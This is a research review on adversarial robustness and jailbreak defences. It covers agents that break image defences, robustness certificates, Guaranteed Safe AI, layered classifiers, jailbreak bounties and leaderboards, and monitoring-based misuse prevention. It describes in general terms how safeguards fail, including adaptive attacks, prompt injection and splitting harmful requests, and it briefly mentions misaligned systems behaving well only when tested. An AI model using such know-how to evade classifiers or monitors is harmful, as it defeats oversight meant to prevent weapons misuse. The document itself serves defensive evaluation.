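This history matters for catastrophic risk because the errors all overstated robustness. The failure of one attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed, so measured robustness is at best an upper limit on true robustness. A company that used only standard attacks to test a safeguard against biological weapons could make the same mistake, with much worse results.

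### AI agents that break defences

Finding these errors has depended on a small number of skilled people. Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether AI agents could do this work. They searched more than 600,000 preprints and found 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code did not run, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They also took 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course.

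An agent is given the code for a defence and 1,000 pictures, and must alter the pictures within the usual limits so that the defended model gets them wrong. It succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy below half. Carlini and colleagues had the agent work in the order a human expert would. It first gets the model to run, then makes it possible to calculate gradients, then tries the single-step attack of 2014, and finally extends that attack to many steps.

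In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. The attempts in those tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. In the version published later that year, Carlini and colleagues report that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises.

Ordinary programming problems caused many of the agents' failures. In March the best agent got only 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, and could calculate usable gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so the 2025 scores almost certainly understate what they can do now. A break in this benchmark is also not conclusive evidence against a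 defence, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes used simplified versions or imperfect settings.

If agents can do this work reliably, a developer could run an adaptive test on every new safeguard for a few dollars. Attackers could run the same tests. Carlini and colleagues therefore also suggest using the benchmark as an early warning, since an AI system that cannot break a simple image defence is unlikely to be able to exploit more advanced AI systems. The old image defences now bear on catastrophic risk in a way their inventors did not intend, because they can be used to measure a dangerous ability.

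### An attacker who has to be invisible

The best-known objection to adversarial example research came partly from researchers in the field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined more than fifty papers on defences against small changes to inputs. Most of the papers cited security as their motive, and nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and can change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would face those limits, and found none.

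Their examples show how much freedom real attackers have. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers do not mind. A spammer designs an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The simplest attack is to keep submitting unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes that easier, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

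Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defence had withstood many attacks under the usual rules, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could change the background freely, provided that the digit stayed legible. In another test, they drew random lines across the digits without using any knowledge of the model, and typically needed six tries to find a line that caused an error.

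Practitioners seem to have had similar doubts. *Ares* (2022), which presents a tool for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but considered them futuristic.

Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of the argument and said so in the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Developers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to how often they expect to face one. For one model in the paper, the defence was worth having only if attackers would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

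That figure treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error caused by an attacker did 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the same calculation would justify the defence even if attackers were present in only about one in 13,000 uses. Catastrophic risk therefore strengthens the case for defending against rare attackers. It doesn't strengthen the case for a defence that assumes the wrong kind of attacker, such as one who can make only tiny changes to a harmless input, because someone seeking instructions for a weapon can word the request however they like.

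Goodfellow also defended the small-change problem as basic research. He and his colleagues had intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to measure, and hoped that its solutions would work more widely. By 2018 the best solutions trained models directly for the test, and Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign that these solutions carried over to other kinds of attack. The failure on MNIST backgrounds supports their view. Robustness to small changes may still be necessary for a model that nobody can fool, but it is far from sufficient.

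### What the field learned about testing

A better argument for the field is that its lasting product is a method, in which researchers state a threat model and then attack their own defence as hard as they can within it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini and other prominent researchers on both attack and defence, asks evaluators to begin with their reason for testing, because the harm an attacker could do depends on the setting. Gilmer and colleagues add that a test must be faulty if a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, since the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker.

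None of this is specific to images. Anthropic states which attacker its weapons filter is meant to stop, and testers spent many hours looking for ways around that specific filter. Two researchers from the adversarial examples field, Carlini and Rando, have also moved to Anthropic after working on *AutoAdvExBench* at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich.

But only a fairly small part of the literature deserves the credit. The method came largely from researchers who broke defences and wrote guides to testing, whereas many of the other papers proposed defences, including those that failed. The field also had to relearn some old lessons. Gilmer and colleagues point out that researchers on spam and malicious software had already studied realistic attackers, and that work on small changes to inputs developed with little connection to theirs. An estimator who accepts the argument about method has good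 reason to include the work on attacks and evaluation, but much less reason to include every paper that improved a CIFAR-10 score by a point.

### From pictures to language

Large language models (LLMs) give attackers the freedom that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to consider, since a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot can write anything. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that this freedom has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The paper's 2026 version has the subtitle *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

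Their first point is that a successful attack is harder to identify on a chatbot than on an image classifier. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but that model can also be wrong or open to attack. A defence that relies on a filter much like the judge may score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses.

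Finding the worst attack is also harder for language models. Colour values in an image can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient. Text consists of separate words and fragments, and there is no simple measure of harm to maximise. Rando and colleagues report that automated methods often produce gibberish, and that people still find stronger attacks through methods such as role play and long conversations. This weakens adversarial training, which depends on finding something close to the worst input. Developers of language models can train on known jailbreaks, but they have no equivalent of steps 1 to 4 that reliably finds new ones.

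Results on chatbots are also difficult to compare over time, because companies change the chatbots without notice and surround them with other safeguards. An outside researcher may not know which system a result applies to. By contrast, anyone can download the models on RobustBench and attack them again years later.

Rando and colleagues set out and partly accept some more hopeful views. One is that measurable progress is slower because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, which matter more. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to withhold certain information from everyone, while a classifier has to answer "cat" for cats and never for dogs. But an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Rando and colleagues also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but say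 this mostly reflects progress against typical attacks, not the worst ones.

The field's failures carry over to language models better than its successes do. In 2017 researchers tried to detect adversarial images from unusual patterns inside the network, and Carlini and Wagner got past the detectors. Some recent defences for language models look for internal patterns that precede harmful answers, and Rando and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can get past several of these too. The earlier failures with images were a good reason to test these defences with adaptive attacks before relying on them, though not proof that they would fail.

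Most of the leaderboard's positive results apply only to image classifiers. Training on hundreds of millions of artificial photographs does not help a chatbot refuse a request for a pathogen. The limit of 8/255 has no counterpart in jailbreaking either. It made sense for pictures because a small change should leave a cat looking like a cat, but a chatbot should withhold a weapon recipe however the user words the request. Most proofs of robustness also depend on some such limit on the attacker, which researchers cannot assume for jailbreaks.

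## What do robustness certificates guarantee?

A robustness certificate proves that no permitted change to a given input can alter the model's output. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right and for which such a proof exists. Tests tend to overstate a model's robustness, but certificates understate it, because a model may be stable on inputs for which nobody can find a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack. The model's true robust accuracy lies between the two.

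### Carrying intervals through a network

Bound propagation works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit in a network could take. For example, if a network has two inputs, both equal to 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1, then each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

1. Unit A adds the two inputs, so its value lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Unit B subtracts the second input from the first, so its value lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
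2. The network replaces negative values with zero, as many real ones do. A's range stays the same, and B's becomes 0 to 0.2.
3. The output is A − 2B. Taking the lowest A and the highest B gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

If the network answers "cat" whenever the output is above zero, no permitted change can alter that answer.

The figure of 0.4 is too low, though. A is lowest when both inputs are 0.4, but B is highest when the first input is 0.6, so the two can't happen at once. The output never actually falls below 0.6. If an output of at least 0.5 were required for the answer "cat", the method would fail to prove the answer safe, even though it was. In a deep network, the gap between the calculated minimum and the true one grows with every layer.

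One remedy is to express each bound as a formula in the inputs, which preserves some of the connection between A and B. Another is to split the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. When B is negative, the output is A, which is at least 0.8. When B is positive, the output is three times the second input minus the first, which is at least 0.6. Together the two cases give the exact answer. But a real network has thousands of such units, and each split can double the number of cases.

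### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network and takes its most common answer on many noisy copies of a picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

- *R* is the certified radius. To measure a change against it, square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root.
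- *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, with colour values running from 0 to 1.
- *p*_A is the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*_B is the probability of the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. Since 99% of the curve lies below a point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326.

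With *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof works because changing the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap enough that the vote cannot change much. In this example, a change of size 1 leaves the original answer with at least 63% of the votes, however the network classifies the new copies. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to half. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the probabilities alone.

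A radius of 1.16 is small for a full-sized photograph. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, each value changes by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three quarters of one grey level on the usual scale of 255. The attacker could instead change only 1,000 values by about nine levels each, but could not repaint a large patch. A certificate would need a radius of about 12 to cover a change of 8/255 in every value, the usual limit in tests on small pictures.

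The method's great advantage is that it works on a network of any size or design. Its main drawback is that the network must be run many times. Nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it from samples, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, researchers can be 99.9% sure that *p*_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 at the same noise level. More noise would extend the radius but make pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the ordinary accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers fell from 67% to 44% as *σ* rose from 0.25 to 1.

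### How much can researchers certify?

The table's bound-propagation figures come from a test set that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The smoothing figures come from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

| Pictures | Method | Limit on the change | Certified accuracy |
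|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bound propagation | 2/255 in every value | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bound propagation | 8/255 in every value | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | Radius 0.75 | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | Radius 1.5 | 32.7% |

Spread evenly, the two smoothing limits come to about 3.5 grey levels per value on CIFAR-10 and one level on ImageNet.

Other methods have beaten some of these results. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the clear leader on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a different approach that limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that the leading methods on ImageNet use diffusion models, a type of image generator, and run 9 to 12 times slower than the paper's own method.

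However, networks with certified robustness tend to be less accurate. The CIFAR-10 network with 35.5% certified accuracy classifies 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best adversarially trained network classifies 93.7% correctly, and 73.7% under attack. Some of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack reflects missing proofs rather than real weakness. In a test reported by Ladner and colleagues, a leading verification program ran on six such networks and timed out on 5% of 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

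The competition, held every year since 2020, also shows how large a network these programs can handle. Each query gives a network and a property, and a program must either prove the property or find a counterexample. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It combines bound propagation with branch and bound. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, or learned numbers. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG-16, some of which let the attacker change only a single pixel.

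Transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, are much harder to certify. Chatbots have billions of parameters, but the two transformers in the main robustness test had only 68,000 to 76,000, because the test's designers made them shallow and narrow. The attacker could change each input value by only 1/255. The designers had removed the easiest properties, and the winning program proved 123 of the remaining 200. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the organisers penalised it for ten answers on other tests, and this test contains few false properties that could expose a faulty program.

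Bugs are a general problem for these programs because a certificate is usually just the program's answer, without a proof. Even the competition's winner gave one wrong answer, on a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that a network's answer will stay the same under any small change to the input, but not that the answer is correct. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may be certified to keep making that mistake. Researchers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because people have labelled the test pictures, but they can't do this for the pictures a car's camera takes on the road, which nobody has labelled.

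Certified accuracy is also measured on a particular set of test pictures. In fog or at night, the network may be right less often, and its votes may be closer. Each new picture needs its own certificate, and the share that get one could be much lower than in the test.

The permitted changes are usually chosen because they are mathematically convenient. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the common form of smoothing covers only a ball around the input, and describes work on other shapes. Some competition queries cover physical changes, such as a camera moving in a room, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a robot's camera shakes.

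### Certificates for language models

Words can't be changed by small amounts, as pixels can, so certificates for language models usually cover attacks that add or change up to a set number of words or word fragments. A 2023 method called erase-and-check defends against attackers who add meaningless text to a harmful request. A filter checks the full prompt, then checks it without the last word, then without the last two, and so on. If any version looks harmful, the system refuses. If the filter recognises the original request as harmful and the attacker adds up to 20 words at the end, the system is certain to refuse, because one of the 21 versions checked must be the original request.

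The number of versions the filter must check rises steeply if the attacker can insert words anywhere. For a prompt of 100 words with up to three insertions, it would have to check 166,751 versions. Each extra check is also another chance to refuse a harmless prompt by mistake. The guarantee does not cover harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise even without the added words.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea of a vote in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their system makes many copies of a prompt, keeping the fixed parts and deleting random pieces of the rest, and compares the model's responses to them. A simplified example shows why this can yield a proof. Suppose each copy keeps a random 20 words out of 100, and the model refuses 99% of the copies of a harmful request. If an attacker replaces two words, about 64% of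 the copies will contain neither replacement. The attacker can therefore influence only about 36% of the votes, so at least 63% will still be refusals. With three replacements, the guaranteed share of refusals falls just below half and the proof fails.

Deleting so much text makes prompts hard to understand, so Cheng and colleagues trained the model further on incomplete prompts. In tests on Llama 3, a language model from Meta, the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. But the proof covers only a limited number of changed words, and the defence needs many runs of the model to answer one prompt.

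The verification competition instead uses two tiny networks that classify sentences. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, found the smallest box that contained the numbers for all of them, and asked whether the classifier gave every point in the box the same label. The winning program proved that it did for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

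Ladner and colleagues cite the test designers' suggestion that such classifiers could screen requests to larger systems. This is closer to real jailbreaks because it allows rewording, but the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A new wording could fall outside the box, where the certificate does not apply.

All three approaches cover prompts that are measurably close to one the system already handles correctly. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon has no reason to stay close to such a prompt. A useful certificate would have to show that no prompt can extract working instructions, but proving that requires a mathematical definition of "working instructions".

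### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious case for proof as a defence against catastrophe comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, a co-author of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They propose that advanced AI systems should come with a guarantee built from three components:

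- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is weak evidence of safety. They note that ChatGPT's users got round its safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Besides missing attacks, testers could be misled by a misaligned system that behaves well only because it recognises the test. For systems that could cause a catastrophe, Dalrymple and colleagues want the kind of assurance that regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

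One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before anyone makes them. The specification would require it to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen, and the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. For each sequence, the system would verify whether the risk of harmful use was below a set limit.

The obvious objection is that nobody can write down the specification or the world model for a general-purpose system. Whether a chatbot's advice harms somebody depends on facts about that person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure of harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. The world model would often have to predict human behaviour in detail, which nobody can do.

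Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. This bound can fall quickly as the number of steps grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it is 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow as easily as they suggest, because the system's knowledge may be spread through its weights in a form that nobody can inspect, and a guarantee must cover every way of causing harm, not just the one a dangerous plan relies on. They fairly point out that all safety methods rely on assumptions and that their method opens these to challenge, but that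 doesn't make the assumptions any easier to write down.

The most convincing reply is that narrow guarantees would be valuable even if the general programme failed and no one could certify a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that provably reject anyone without the right credentials. These properties are far easier to specify than "harm", and such machines would reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse.

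### Do existing papers feed the programme?

Most certified-robustness research contributes little to Guaranteed Safe AI. Its proofs relate a network's inputs to its outputs, for example by showing that a label will not change, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about how those outputs affect the world. They cite general work on verifying neural networks, but no paper devoted to randomised smoothing or bound propagation. Their approach may not require proofs about the network, because a verifier could check each program or plan that the network produces.

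The connection is stronger for networks that control machines. One competition test uses small networks that recommend turns to help aircraft avoid collisions. Programs must determine whether the recommendations meet explicit safety rules across ranges of positions and speeds. Clark Barrett, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, helped write those rules. The best programs settled all 186 queries. Another test combines a controller with a model of the machine's motion, and programs must determine whether the machine will always stay within safe limits. This second test has all three components of Guaranteed Safe AI, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

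Dalrymple and colleagues also expected AI to take over much of formal proof, and the competition supports that expectation. Vibecheck, the runner-up, was new in 2026, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 queries, only 56 fewer than the winner. As verification becomes easier, the missing specifications and world models become the main obstacle. An estimator who finds the programme promising therefore has reason to count work on general verification tools and provably safe controllers, but little reason to count a paper that raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

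## Do jailbreak defences reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse?

Jailbreak defences can prevent a catastrophe only if a chatbot's help would matter to someone trying to cause one. There is some evidence that it would. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. Carrying out a protocol is much harder than writing it, so the study doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. But it does suggest that a novice loses useful help when a model refuses.

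Nobody can prove that a chatbot will always refuse, so developers put several imperfect safeguards one behind another and test them by attacking them.

### What each layer catches

In refusal training, developers reward the model for declining harmful requests. This stops people who ask directly, but some who disguise their requests still succeed.

Developers place classifiers around the model, usually smaller models that label text as harmful or harmless. An input classifier checks the user's request. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The output classifier often catches attacks that the input classifier missed, since a disguised question may still get an openly harmful answer. Anthropic uses the term "exchange classifier" for one that reads the request and answer together. Developers can also monitor the model's hidden reasoning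 or its internal calculations.

Account monitoring means tracking users' behaviour over time. A company can check its customers' identities, search for suspicious patterns across conversations, have staff read the worst cases, and ban people. This catches someone who occasionally gets past the classifiers but leaves a record of failed attempts. It does little about an attacker whose messages all look innocent.

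Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. If two classifiers each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, comparing separate language models with a probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes as it writes. The probe's scores matched a language model's less closely than two language models' scores matched each other, and pairing the probe with a language model blocked more attacks than pairing two language models. In their example, a probe also takes about 20,000 times less computation than a small separate classifier.

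SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of one layer of defence hiding a fault in another. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. With the outer biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, a regression from earlier models. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have hidden the fault from users, and perhaps from OpenAI if nobody had tested the model without them.

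### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic published detailed tests of its classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues. The training begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards writes sample questions and answers for each topic. Software then translates, rewords and disguises these samples, and the classifiers learn from the results. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

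Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nobody got all ten in an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts (the total could be as low as 3,200 or as high as 7,400). When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, nobody got more than six answers. One apparent success exploited a software error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. A real attacker could have used the same error, so testing the classifier alone would not have been enough.

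The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version and tested it automatically. It refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests, or about one in 260, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The long human test was done on the prototype, so the paper does not show that any one system both withstood such a test and refused few harmless requests.

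Later attackers did find universal jailbreaks. The table gives results from Cunningham and colleagues for four versions of the defence, ending with the one described at the start of this report. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Real requests refused |
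|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the flaws in the older system were universal jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions, and attackers took 27 hours on average to find them. They found one in the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. Participants in the paid programme found none in the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found at least one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

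The final version has the lowest rate of serious flaws, but too few flaws were found to show that it is the most robust. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 flaws on average, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the older system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The fall in cost is much clearer, and it matters because a company is more likely to keep a safeguard that costs almost nothing.

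The refusal rate of one in 2,000 requests is an average that includes requests about recipes and spreadsheets, so biologists are likely to meet far more refusals. SecureBio regularly tests models on biology prompts written by experts, some hazardous and some harmless. According to its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. A developer can make almost any defence look strong by making the model refuse more, which is why the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

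### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the defences' inventors had usually tried a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose attack program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using three kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the adapted ones.

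This repeats the history of adversarial images and is a good reason to ignore a near-zero success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks. It is weaker evidence about whether defences can stop people from using AI to make weapons. Several of the 12 defences deal with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack another person's AI agent, usually to the harm of that agent's user. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take.

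The effort a jailbreak takes matters a great deal for misuse, since many would-be attackers have little skill or patience. The UK AI Security Institute has measured this effort on commercial systems and found universal jailbreaks in every one it tested. For one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse. Jailbreaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

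That is progress, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend, and biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend best. The UK AI Security Institute often found it much easier to get models to comply with other kinds of harmful request. Seven hours of work would also do little to deter a well-funded group. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak may become a poor measure of how difficult an attack is.

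Models do not become much more robust just by becoming more capable. In data from a public attack contest, the institute found that differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. It attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort developers put into them.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's researchers measured these differences between companies in July 2026. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, they collected 67 common attack techniques and combined them in 1,500 ways. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose the other 500. They tried each combination on a few harmful requests, then tested the promising ones on larger sets. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 requests in one area, such as biology or cyberattacks.

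| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations suggests that fewer than about 0.3% work, but more than 100 million combinations are possible, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which tend to work best against strong defences, and did not check whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone build a weapon.

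Another test in the same month found weaknesses in every model. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Both findings can be true, because a model's safeguards can fail occasionally even if no single method gets past them on most requests.

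The more recent *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that one attempt gets help with biological weapons at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Skill still matters, since only about a quarter of the participants had any success.

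One company's defences reduce misuse less when other companies' models are easier to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another. If Grok 4.5 could give the same help as Claude Fable 5, improving Claude's defences further would mostly send attackers elsewhere. It would still make any abilities that only Claude had harder to misuse, and other companies could copy the methods. FAR.AI says there are known defences against every weakness it found.

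Outsiders may find it harder to check such defences in future. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The companies' own tests are useful, but independent attackers have repeatedly found problems that developers missed.

### Could monitoring do the job instead?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Aidan O'Gara argued that work on adversarial robustness should count as AI safety research because it limits catastrophic misuse. Models trained to refuse harmful requests still complied when attacked, and ten years of work on image classifiers suggested that the problem would not be solved quickly. But O'Gara thought that researchers could make progress by studying realistic attackers, and that even an imperfect defence would stop people who couldn't invent new attacks.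 The argument assumes that the most dangerous models are closed, so users can access them only through the developer's service.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed that robustness would help but doubted that companies needed much more of it. In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which grew out of a reply to O'Gara, he proposes a way to offer a model with advanced knowledge of biology:

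1. Remove the riskiest biology from the main model's training data, and offer a separate biology model at a higher price to customers who prove their identity.
2. Have several different AI monitors score every exchange. Some see only the question or only the answer, and some see a version with random parts missing.
3. Have human experts read the most suspicious exchanges, perhaps one in a thousand.
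4. Ban anyone who seems to be seeking a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model, and report suspected weapon-makers to the police.

The plan relies on the number of questions that a weapon-maker would need to ask, which Greenblatt guesses is in the hundreds or thousands. He takes 100 to keep the sum simple. Suppose that the monitors and human readers together have only a 5% chance of catching each dangerous query. The user gets away with one query 95% of the time, but with all 100 only

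0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6% of the time. The company therefore catches the user 99.4% of the time, even though its monitoring misses 19 dangerous queries out of 20.

If 200 people tried independently, there would still be about a 70% chance that at least one got through. Greenblatt answers that the company would detect the other attempts. If the police had more than three investigations open at once, the company would have to improve its monitoring substantially or shut the service down.

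O'Gara replied that the monitors are AI models too, so attackers can try to fool them, and that having people read the messages instead would be expensive. If a subscriber sends 300 messages a month and a reader spends 15 seconds on each, the reading takes 75 minutes and costs $6.25 at $5 an hour, nearly a third of a $20 subscription. A monitor that could safely dismiss 99% of messages would cut the cost to about six cents. Greenblatt accepted that robust monitors would make the plan cheaper and better, so they disagreed mainly about whether existing monitors were good enough.

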